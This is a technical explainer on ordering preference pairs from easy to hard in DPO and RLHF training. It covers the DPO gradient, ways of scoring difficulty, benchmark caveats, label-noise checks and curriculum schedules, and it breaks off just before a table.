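# Easy-to-hard ordering of prompts and preference pairs in DPO and RLHF

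## What preference training does and why order might matter

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and adjust the model toward the better one. The two standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). With both, developers usually train on the data in random order. Some researchers sort it from easy to hard instead, and several report better models.

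The preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public collection of more than 60,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 scored on a ten-point scale, range from easy to hard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the prompt "How many chloroplasts do hyenas have?" among the easiest. One answer explains that hyenas are animals and that animals have no chloroplasts, and it scored 10. The other puts the number at around 100 and scored 2. Among the hardest, the paper lists a prompt that asks for a creative substitute for the word "INSERT" in a sentence about adding ideas to a brainstorming session. Both answers chose "INFUSE" and scored 8, but one infused ideas "into" the session and the other "to" it. Should a model train on pairs like the first before pairs like the second, or the reverse, or does the order make no difference?

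### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). The score gap is the difference between the two responses' quality scores, which is 8 points for the hyena pair and 0 for the "INSERT" pair. Pairs with a large gap are easy. Roughly half the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores within about a point of each other, so they are not easy.

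To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

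If the rewards are equal the probability is one half, and the label "chosen" is a coin flip.

RLHF puts this model to work in the second of its three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Next they collect comparisons and fit a separate network, the reward model, whose scores reproduce those comparisons under Bradley-Terry. In the last phase reinforcement learning pushes the policy, meaning the language model in training, toward high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

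$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. The penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate for text similar to its training data.

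Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the policy that solves the problem above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, but it depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a pair share their prompt. When Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability written purely in terms of the policy and the reference model, and DPO trains the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible:

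$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big]$$

$$m_\theta = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l), \qquad \Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to the whole response $y$. $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the change in that response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy. The implicit margin $m_\theta$ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. A lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further because the margin must be larger to reduce the loss by the same amount.

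### What a single pair does to the policy

The case for caring about order starts with the gradient of this loss. The derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the derivative of $m_\theta$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\;\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big]$$

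Training steps against the gradient. Each pair therefore raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, with a force that its weight sets. (The $\beta$ in front scales all pairs alike.)

At the first step of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit margin is zero and every pair has weight $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Suppose the policy later builds up a margin of 50 on the hyena pair, which is smaller than it sounds because log-probabilities add up over the words of a response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.007$, and the pair moves the policy about 75 times less than it did at the start. If the policy had learned the pair backwards, with a margin of −50, the weight would be about 0.993.

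How fast a pair's weight falls as its margin grows depends heavily on $\beta$. Pang and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.01$, where a margin of 50 leaves the weight at 0.38, not far below its starting value of 0.5. So the common remark that DPO "ignores" pairs it has already learned is true at some values of $\beta$ but mostly false at others. Anyone comparing two curricula should check $\beta$ first.

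The weight depends on the pair's implicit margin, which measures how far the current policy has moved from the reference model on that pair, and not directly on the score gap, which is a property of the data. A supervised fine-tuned model may well already assign a higher probability to the answer that hyenas have no chloroplasts, but DPO still gives that pair the full starting weight of 0.5, because the margin doesn't include what the reference model already preferred.

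Order can matter because the weight and direction of each pair's update depend on the current parameters, which earlier pairs have shaped. If each pair pushed the policy by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, training would just add up the pushes and the sequence would be irrelevant. In a single pass through the data, as in the main runs of Pang and colleagues, each pair's weight depends on what the policy has generalised from the pairs before it. The hyena question would have no margin at the very start of training, but after thousands of pairs that reward factual correctness, it may have a comfortable margin and change the policy little.

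The direction of the gradient also differs between easy and hard pairs. The two "INSERT" answers are identical up to the point where one uses "into" and the other "to". The gradients for the shared words cancel, leaving little more than a push toward one preposition over the other. A careful editor would prefer the chosen answer, since one infuses ideas into something, so the pair does teach a small point of usage that the scores don't reflect.

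### Where curricula come from

A curriculum is a rule for which examples a model sees at each point in training. The idea that easy examples should come first is older than modern deep learning. Animal trainers call it shaping. In 1993, the psychologist Jeffrey Elman argued from experiments with a small recurrent network learning a simple grammar that starting small could make it possible to learn what otherwise could not be learned. Later work by Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned his conclusions.

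*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the idea in machine learning and defined it formally. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of training examples the model should ultimately learn from, and let $\lambda$ increase from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Each example gets a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, and at stage $\lambda$ the learner trains on examples drawn in proportion to $W_\lambda(z)P(z)$. The sequence is a curriculum if the entropy (roughly, the diversity) of the data keeps rising and no example's weight ever falls. At $\lambda = 1$ every weight is 1, so the learner trains on $P(z)$ itself.

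Most preference curricula break the second condition. Under the 2009 definition, easy examples stay in the mix once they have appeared, and training ends on the full dataset. A run that sorts preference pairs from easy to hard by score gap and passes through them once never returns to the easy pairs, so it ends on only the hardest ones. Calling these methods curricula lends them some credibility from the 2009 work, but the evidence for that version doesn't automatically apply to them.

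The definition also doesn't specify what "easy" means. For preference data, the difficulty can come from the prompt, as with a hard mathematics question that the model answers badly every time, or from the pair, as with the two prepositions. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats these two kinds of difficulty separately and orders training data by both.

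### The intuitive arguments for and against

Bengio and colleagues offered two reasons why training on easy examples first might help. The learner wastes less time on examples that are noisy or that it is not yet ready to use. Early training on a smoother version of the problem may also steer the parameters into a region from which later training finds a better solution.

Both reasons can apply to preference pairs. A large score gap means the judge was probably right about which answer is better, so starting with these pairs gives the early updates, which set the policy's general direction, reliable labels. When the gap is near zero, the label may reflect chance variation in the scores. Pang and colleagues add that easy pairs give clearer and more consistent signals. They trained a separate model on each of three 5,000-pair subsets of UltraFeedback and found that results got worse as the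 pairs got harder.

That experiment compares which pairs a model trains on, not the order in which it sees them. The 2009 paper contains a similar result on a toy problem, where a simple classifier trained only on clean examples had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.1% for one trained on the full mix. The paper notes that this comparison did not yet involve a curriculum. If easy pairs are simply better data, the hard ones can be dropped. Using a curriculum also assumes that hard pairs become useful after the model has trained on easy ones.

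However, easy pairs may teach a model very little. A model that has been through supervised fine-tuning rarely needs to be taught that a book is not an animal (another of UltraFeedback's easiest items), and training on such pairs takes time away from learning to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that some examples are "too easy" to improve the current model and that a learner would do best near the limit of its abilities.

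Under easy-to-hard order, the last updates use the least reliable labels, and no later updates correct them. The gradient weight makes this worse because, once the policy has learned from the easy pairs what a good answer generally looks like, the hard pairs that contradict this have negative margins and so get the largest weights, whether they are subtle corrections or labelling mistakes. The policy can also forget what it learned from the easy pairs, since they are no longer in the data.

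Learning-rate schedules reduce this worry but make the comparison harder to interpret. Training runs typically shrink the step size as they go, and Pang and colleagues did so smoothly with a cosine schedule. When the data is sorted from easy to hard, the easy pairs get the large steps and the hard pairs get the small ones. Some of the apparent benefit of ordering could therefore come from reducing the influence of noisy pairs, which one could do more directly by giving them less weight.

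Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether easy-to-hard ordering helps. Pang and colleagues report that sorting pairs by score gap beat random order. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sorted by prompt difficulty instead and found no gain over random order.

### How the experiments keep score

Three benchmarks recur in this literature, and in all of them a language model acts as the judge.

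*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. A language model marks each answer out of ten, and curriculum papers usually report the average mark.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. A judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Judges favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To control for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range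 to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 real user queries down to 500 demanding prompts (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). The score is again a win rate, measured against an older GPT-4 model.

Across twenty leading models of early 2024, Li and colleagues found that Arena-Hard could confidently separate 87.4% of model pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, but MT-Bench only 22.6%. A gain of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a curriculum helps. Scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable, because each paper uses its own judge. Pang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 throughout.

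### Three things that change at once

A curriculum is often run in stages, each a block of training on one difficulty group. *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) uses three stages and describes its method as the first curriculum for DPO. Its best-performing version differed from ordinary training in more than the order of the pairs.

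At the start of each new stage, they also replaced the reference model with the policy from the previous stage. This resets every implicit margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, so the policy can move further than it could with a fixed reference, regardless of the order of the pairs.

The responses can also change between stages. Some methods sample new answers from the current policy, score them and build new pairs, a step called on-policy refresh. Later stages then train on text the policy would write, which may help whether or not the pairs are ordered by difficulty.

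Staged training is usually compared with a random-order baseline, which trains on the same pairs, shuffled, in one run with a fixed reference model. If the staged run also updates the reference model and refreshes the responses, a higher score could come from either of those changes or from the order. Isolating the effect of order requires a random-stage control, which keeps the stages and reference updates but assigns pairs to stages at random.

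## Scoring how hard a prompt or a preference pair is

Sorting preference data by difficulty requires a score for how hard each prompt or pair is. Published curricula use at least seven different scores, and some of them barely correlate with each other. When a curriculum fails, the cause may therefore be the score rather than the idea of easy-to-hard ordering.

### Scores for pairs

The simplest score is the score gap:

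$$G = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the quality score that a judge, a reward model or a person gave to response $y$. Pang and colleagues used the GPT-4 scores that come with UltraFeedback, so they didn't have to score the responses themselves. Those scores are coarse, so sorting by gap barely distinguishes among the 7,387 pairs, out of roughly 61,000, that have a gap below 0.5.

Some datasets contain rankings instead of scores. There, the usual measure is the rank distance:

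$$D = \text{rank}(y_l) - \text{rank}(y_w)$$

Pattnaik and colleagues used human rankings of four responses per prompt from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. They paired the best response with the fourth, third and second, which gives rank distances of 3, 2 and 1. For image generators, *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) sorts a batch of images with a reward model and uses the rank difference between two images to set the difficulty of the pair. Rank distance doesn't measure how far apart the responses are in quality, so two neighbours in the ranking may be nearly equal or very different.

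Pattnaik and colleagues also tried a score that needs no outside judge, the difference in log-probability under the reference model:

$$L = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

A large positive $L$ means that the reference model already favors the chosen response. (The implicit margin can't rank pairs before training, since it starts at zero.)

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, worked with safety data, where the chosen response is safe and the rejected one unsafe. They sampled one answer $\hat{y}$ from the model before any safety training and turned all three texts into embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. Their score is the preference alignment margin:

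$$A = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

If the model's own answer has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the safe response and 0.81 with the unsafe one, the margin is −0.19 and the pair counts as hard. The score uses one randomly sampled answer of up to 512 tokens, and the encoder processes only the first 256. Kumar and colleagues expect the cutoff to matter little, since the safety-relevant part of a response usually comes early, but the score would miss harmful content that appears only after the cutoff. They also started from models with the safety guardrails removed, which gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of the prompts on their safety benchmarks. Few of those models' answers would resemble a refusal, so the margin may mostly rank how closely each pair's unsafe response matches the model's own wording. Sampling five answers instead of one for a few hundred prompts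 would show how much the ranking depends on which answer was sampled.

The most expensive pair score is validation loss. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the data in half at random, trained a separate policy with DPO on each half, and computed each pair's loss under the policy that had not seen it:

$$V = -\log \sigma(\beta\, m_{\hat{\theta}})$$

Here $m_{\hat{\theta}}$ is the pair's implicit margin under that auxiliary policy. They repeated the split three times and averaged the results. This takes six half-size training runs, about three times the compute of the DPO run the scores are meant to improve.

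Validation loss is a proxy for a more direct measure of difficulty, the learned step. This is the training step after which $\beta m_\theta$ stays permanently above 0.4. (At the $\beta = 0.01$ that Gao and colleagues used in training, that is an implicit margin of 40.) They followed 300 held-out pairs through 40 runs, covering four models and ten data subsets for each, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Average learned step and average validation loss had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, so validation loss is a good proxy.

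### Scores for prompts

Xiao and colleagues measured the difficulty of a prompt by sampling $N$ responses from the policy, scoring each with a reward model, and taking the mean:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j), \qquad y_j \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

A low mean reward marks a hard prompt, one on which the policy keeps giving poor answers.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* uses the spread of perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A perplexity of 5 means that the average token was about as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely ones. The method samples $N$ responses from the reference model, computes the perplexity of each under a fixed outside model $p$, and takes the standard deviation:

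$$C(x) = \operatorname{sd}_{i=1,\dots,N}\big(\text{PPL}(y_i \mid x)\big), \qquad \text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

In this formula, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. A prompt that asks for the boiling point of water should produce ten near-identical answers and a spread near zero. A vague or demanding prompt allows many kinds of answer, so its spread should be higher.

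Spread is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A request for a poem has a large spread without being hard, and a math problem has a small spread when the model makes the same confident mistake on it ten times.

### Ranking within a prompt or across the dataset

Once each pair has a score, someone must decide what to compare that score with. For example, prompt A might have four responses scored 9, 7, 5 and 2, and prompt B four scored 6, 5.5, 5 and 4.5. Pairing each prompt's best response with its other three gives six pairs.

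| Pair | Score gap | Rank within its prompt | Rank across both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 against 2 | 7 | easy | 1 (easiest) |
| A: 9 against 5 | 4 | medium | 2 |
| A: 9 against 7 | 2 | hard | 3 |
| B: 6 against 4.5 | 1.5 | easy | 4 |
| B: 6 against 5 | 1 | medium | 5 |
| B: 6 against 5.5 | 0.5 | hard | 6 (hardest) |

Pattnaik and colleagues ranked pairs within each prompt. Under their scheme, prompt B's pair, with a gap of 1.5, is easy and goes in the first stage, while prompt A's pair, with a gap of 2, is hard and goes in the last. Pang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues sorted the whole dataset at once, which puts A's pair before B's.

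Kumar and colleagues object that ranking within prompts gives no way to compare difficulty between prompts, so an "easy" pair from one can be harder than a "hard" pair from another. This happens in the example. But a global sort can mix up difficulty with prompt type. If the six pairs go into three stages of two, the first stage holds only prompt A and the last only prompt B. In a real dataset, A might stand for factual questions and B for open-ended writing, and the model would then train on factual questions first and open-ended writing last. Ranking within prompts keeps the same prompts in every stage, so only the gap changes. With a global sort, it helps to count the prompt types in each stage before crediting a result to difficulty.

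The global sort also assumes that a point of score means the same thing everywhere. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, drop that assumption by giving each prompt its own noise scale $q(x)$ in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

Suppose the scores in the example are rewards and both prompts have $q = 1$. A's gap of 2 then gives the better response an 88% chance of being preferred, and B's gap of 1.5 gives 82%, so A's pair is clearer, as the global sort implies. If judgments on prompt A are twice as noisy, the chance for A's better response falls to 73%, and B's pair becomes the clearer one.

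The noise scale $q(x)$ is hard to recover because preferences alone determine only the ratio of the reward difference to $q(x)$, and many datasets have a single pair per prompt. Khorasani and colleagues estimate the scale by pooling information across prompts, but they warn that the estimate may also reflect errors unrelated to annotation noise. Having only one pair per prompt also makes it impossible to rank pairs within prompts, so the global sort is the default for most data.

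Human scores make the problem worse because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. If each prompt has one rater, pairs from raters who often give extreme scores will come first in a global sort by score gap. Counting each rater's pairs in each stage would reveal this.

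### How stable the scores are

Xiao and colleagues estimated each prompt's mean reward from ten samples, after plotting the distribution of mean rewards over all of UltraFeedback's prompts and finding that it looked nearly the same with ten samples as with twenty. This is limited evidence, because prompts can change rank without changing the distribution. They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, and took a p-value below 0.05 as support. A p-value that low is normally evidence that the distributions differ, although with some 61,000 prompts even a trivial difference would be enough to produce it.

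If the four scores for each of prompts A and B were samples from the policy, the means would be 5.75 and 5.25, so B would be slightly harder. But A's scores have a standard deviation of about 3, so the mean of ten such samples has a standard error of about 0.95, nearly twice the difference between the two means. Ten samples per prompt are probably enough to separate the hardest quarter of a dataset from the easiest, but not to rank prompts of similar difficulty reliably. Drawing two independent sets of ten and correlating the rankings would test this directly.

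Prompt difficulty carries over only partly from one model to another. Xiao and colleagues compared the rankings from two policies and found a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 (a correlation between rankings, where 1 means an identical order). One policy was Tulu 3 8B. The paper calls the other Llama in this passage but lists Mistral in its setup. More than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both policies. That is about 60% of the roughly 15,000 prompts in a quarter of the dataset, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A ranking taken from one model would therefore miss about four in ten of the other's hardest prompts.

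The spread of perplexity has been checked more. Three annotators rated 500 UltraFeedback prompts for complexity on a five-point scale, and their average rating had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the score. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the score had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of reasoning steps needed and only 0.31 with prompt length, so it isn't just a measure of length. These checks compare the score with what people consider complex, which isn't always what a model gets wrong.

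The ranking also changed little when it was computed differently. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of prompts keep their relative order. Compared with the default ranking from ten samples, using five gave a tau of 0.85 and using twenty gave 0.95. Replacing the outside model with another of about the same size gave 0.86 or 0.87, and using a 70-billion-parameter model gave 0.83, which means about 91% of prompt pairs kept their order. The 0.68 between two policies is a different measure. For normally distributed scores, it corresponds to a tau of about 0.5, or three pairs in four keeping their order. Scoring UltraFeedback took about 18 hours on one GPU.

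The same paper found a correlation of 0.12 between prompt complexity and the score gap on UltraFeedback, and 0.08 on OpenAssistant. The two scores therefore measure different things, and sorting by one leaves the other in almost random order. Both seem to affect how well DPO works. The paper divided UltraFeedback into a grid by the two scores and measured an ordinary DPO model's win rate over its starting point in each cell. The win rate differed by 22.2% between the easiest and hardest cells, and by up to 15% between cells with the same score gap.

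Their theoretical argument for using two scores is weaker. They claim that when two responses are close in quality, the implicit margin stays near zero and the pair's gradient weight swings between 0 and 1, but a margin near zero keeps the weight near 0.5.

### What goes wrong, and how to notice

When preference pairs are ordered by reward gap, the hard end of the curriculum contains both fine distinctions worth learning and wrong labels, and the gap can't separate them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates human annotators by making the chance of a correct label a sigmoid of the reward gap. With its default setting, a gap of 2 gives a correct label 88% of the time and a gap of 0.5 gives 62%. These numbers are assumptions of the simulation, but it is plausible that labeling errors become more common as the gap shrinks.

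If an independent judge relabels a few hundred small-gap pairs, the rate of agreement can show which kind is more common. Two judges who are each right 62% of the time agree on about 53% of pairs, barely above chance, while two who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. Judges with the same bias can agree on wrong labels, so people should do at least some of the relabelling. For data with several human annotators per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) offers a template. It plots reward-model gaps separately for each level of annotator agreement.

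Gao and colleagues tested the mislabelling theory by sorting a small, high-quality dataset by validation loss and flipping the labels of the hardest 40%. The results did not improve, and they concluded that label noise was not the main reason hard pairs did harm. But the experiment rules out only an extreme version of the theory, in which most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping all of them would leave 70% wrong, and the results would be poor even though noise was a real problem.

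Some wrong labels can't be detected from the score gap between the two responses. Kumar and colleagues checked two popular safety datasets with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The judge agreed with people on 93% of a separate sample of 200 responses, so the problem is real even if the percentages are slightly off. The way to catch these pairs is to judge each response on its own before computing any difficulty score.

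A prompt's low mean reward may reflect the reward model's bias rather than the prompt's difficulty. Bradley-Terry uses only reward differences, so a reward model trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt gets no direct signal about whether, for example, answers to legal questions should score lower on average than poems. That average level is arbitrary, and it affects a prompt's mean reward but cancels out of the score gap between two responses to the prompt.

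Xiao and colleagues scored the same prompts with two reward models that had different training data and loss functions, and the difficulty rankings correlated at about 0.72. The hardest quarters of the two rankings shared more than 9,400 prompts, around 60%. The other 40% or so depend on the choice of reward model and are worth reading by hand. If they are mostly short answers, refusals or one topic, the score reflects the reward model's biases rather than difficulty. Another test is to have a much stronger model answer the hardest prompts. If its answers also get low rewards, the prompts may be hard for all models, or the reward model may give low scores to that kind of prompt however good the answer is. Prompts with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, can show which explanation is right.

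**Log-probability depends on length.** A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and nearly every term is negative. Suppose the reference model gives both responses in a pair an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, and the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100. The totals are −150 and −50, so $L = -100$ and the pair looks very hard, although the difference comes entirely from length. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, an easy-to-hard curriculum sorted by $L$ would put many of the pairs with longer chosen responses last.

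Validation loss can have the same trouble, because the implicit margin is also built from sums over tokens. Khorasani and colleagues divide each response's change in log-probability by its number of tokens before subtracting:

$$\frac{\Delta_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

In a constructed two-prompt case, variation in length alone can make one prompt look noisier than another, and dividing by length removes the effect. To check for this problem, one can correlate the difficulty score with the difference in length between the two responses, then recompute the score per token and count how many pairs change stage. However, dividing by length dilutes the effect of a single decisive word in a long answer.

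**Difficulty scores computed from a model become outdated as the model changes.** Mean reward, the log-probability difference and the preference alignment margin all describe the policy or reference model when the scores are computed. After a few thousand updates, the policy may answer some "hard" prompts well, and the order of the prompts no longer matches their difficulty for the current policy. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) measures how prompt difficulty shifts during training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each response relative to others for the same prompt. The paper treats it as an open question whether moving on to harder prompts keeps helping.

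A score gap from a fixed judge doesn't become outdated in this way, but it was never fitted to the policy. In *Level Up*, Inamdar and Anderson (2026) make the same criticism of fixed difficulty scores in general. They instead test each problem on a series of increasingly capable models and keep the problems that get steadily easier along the series.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a difficulty ranking may go out of date slowly, since models from 2 to 9 billion parameters learned pairs in a similar order. The point at which pairs became too hard to be useful did change with model size. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

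Checking whether the original difficulty ranking still holds during training takes little compute. A few hundred held-out prompts or pairs are rescored with the current policy at each checkpoint, and the new ranking is correlated with the original. Sampling noise causes some disagreement, so the baseline is the correlation between two scorings with the starting model. If the correlation drops toward the 0.68 that Xiao and colleagues found between two different models, the curriculum is using a ranking that matches the current policy's little better than another model's would.

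## Arranging pairs into an easy-to-hard schedule

Once every pair has a difficulty score, a schedule determines when the policy trains on each pair and, sometimes unintentionally, how often. Two schedules built on the same ranking can differ greatly in how many hard pairs the policy trains on. A gain that appears to come from the order may instead come from training on fewer hard pairs.

### One sorted pass, or a few stages

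The simplest schedule sorts the pairs from easy to hard and goes through them once. Each pair is used once, as in a single shuffled pass, so the two runs differ only in order. Most training libraries shuffle by default, so sorting the file has no effect unless the developer turns shuffling off. Sorting also changes the mix of pairs in each batch. A shuffled batch of 32 pairs mixes clear cases with close ones, and the update averages over them. The last batches of a sorted run contain only close cases, so no clear pairs dilute the effect of labeling errors.

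Kumar and colleagues trained Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5 on their safety pairs for five epochs (passes through the data), with the pairs either shuffled or kept in order of preference alignment margin. Both versions used a fixed reference. They then counted harmful answers to prompts from three safety benchmarks that look unlike the training prompts. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the rate was 23.5% with shuffling and 19.3% with sorting. On Qwen3 the rate fell only from 38.1% to 34.5%, and shuffled DPO's rate on one of the three benchmarks had a standard deviation of 10 points across three training runs. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, sorting changed the share on which the model favored the safe response by half a point or less for every model.

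The next simplest schedule is Curri-DPO, by Pattnaik and colleagues, which trains in stages and shuffles the pairs within each one. When Kumar and colleagues reimplemented it, they used three stages, each with five epochs on a third of the data, so the total number of steps matched the other runs. Each pair was still used in five updates, but all five fell within the same third of training. Kumar and colleagues chose three stages after trying one, three, five and seven on a validation set, with a single run of each.

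Training in stages can also reduce accuracy. In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on preference pairs at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 asks about one named image, level 2 asks for a comparison of several named images, and level 3 asks the model to find the image that fits a description. For LLaVA-1.5, training on level 2 alone gave an average accuracy of 48.1% on three benchmarks. Training on level 1 and then level 2 gave 44.8%, lower than level 1 alone (47.1%). Training on all three levels mixed together gave 49.0%, compared with 45.6% in easy-to-hard order. Their explanation is that level 1 questions name the image to look at, and the model comes to rely on that cue. If so, the later stages had to undo that reliance.

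Each level in that experiment is a different kind of task, so its result is weak evidence about sorting one kind of question by score gap. But it is a good reason to read the easiest block before training on it and look for shortcuts that would solve it.

### The growing pool

A growing pool starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones without removing the easy ones, which avoids an abrupt change between stages. This meets the 2009 definition of a curriculum, which a single sorted pass violates.

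Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known version in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Each example gets a difficulty rank $d$ between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest). At step $t$ of $T$, only examples with $d \le c(t)$ are eligible, where

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

and $c_0$ is the share of the data in the pool at the start. The square root makes the pool grow quickly at first and slowly later. Kumar and colleagues borrowed the schedule for DPO with $c_0 = 0.01$. With their 7,371 training pairs for Llama 3, the pool starts with about 74 pairs, reaches about 740 after 1% of the steps and holds half the data after a quarter of them. The harder half then arrives over the remaining three quarters.

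The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. It follows in a few lines, as a derivation from the schedule and not a measurement of any training run. Let $\tau = t/T$ be the fraction of training completed and take $c_0$ close to zero, so that $c \approx \sqrt{\tau}$. A pair at rank $d$ becomes eligible when $\sqrt{\tau} = d$, that is, at $\tau = d^2$. From then on the pool holds a fraction $\sqrt{\tau}$ of the data. If each batch is a uniform sample from the pool, every pair in it comes up $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ times as often as it would under uniform sampling from the full dataset. Averaged over the whole run, the pair's exposure relative to uniform sampling is

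$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{d\tau}{\sqrt{\tau}} = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pairs therefore appear about twice as often as in a random-order run, the middle pair equally often, and the hardest almost never. The easier half of the data gets 75% of all updates, and the hardest quarter gets about 6%. Including $c_0$ changes the relative frequency from $2(1-d)$ to $2(1-d)/(1-c_0^2)$ for pairs outside the starting pool, a difference of one part in ten thousand at $c_0 = 0.01$.

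Here are the expected numbers of updates in a five-epoch run, next to a pool that grows linearly, for which the same calculation gives $-\ln d$:

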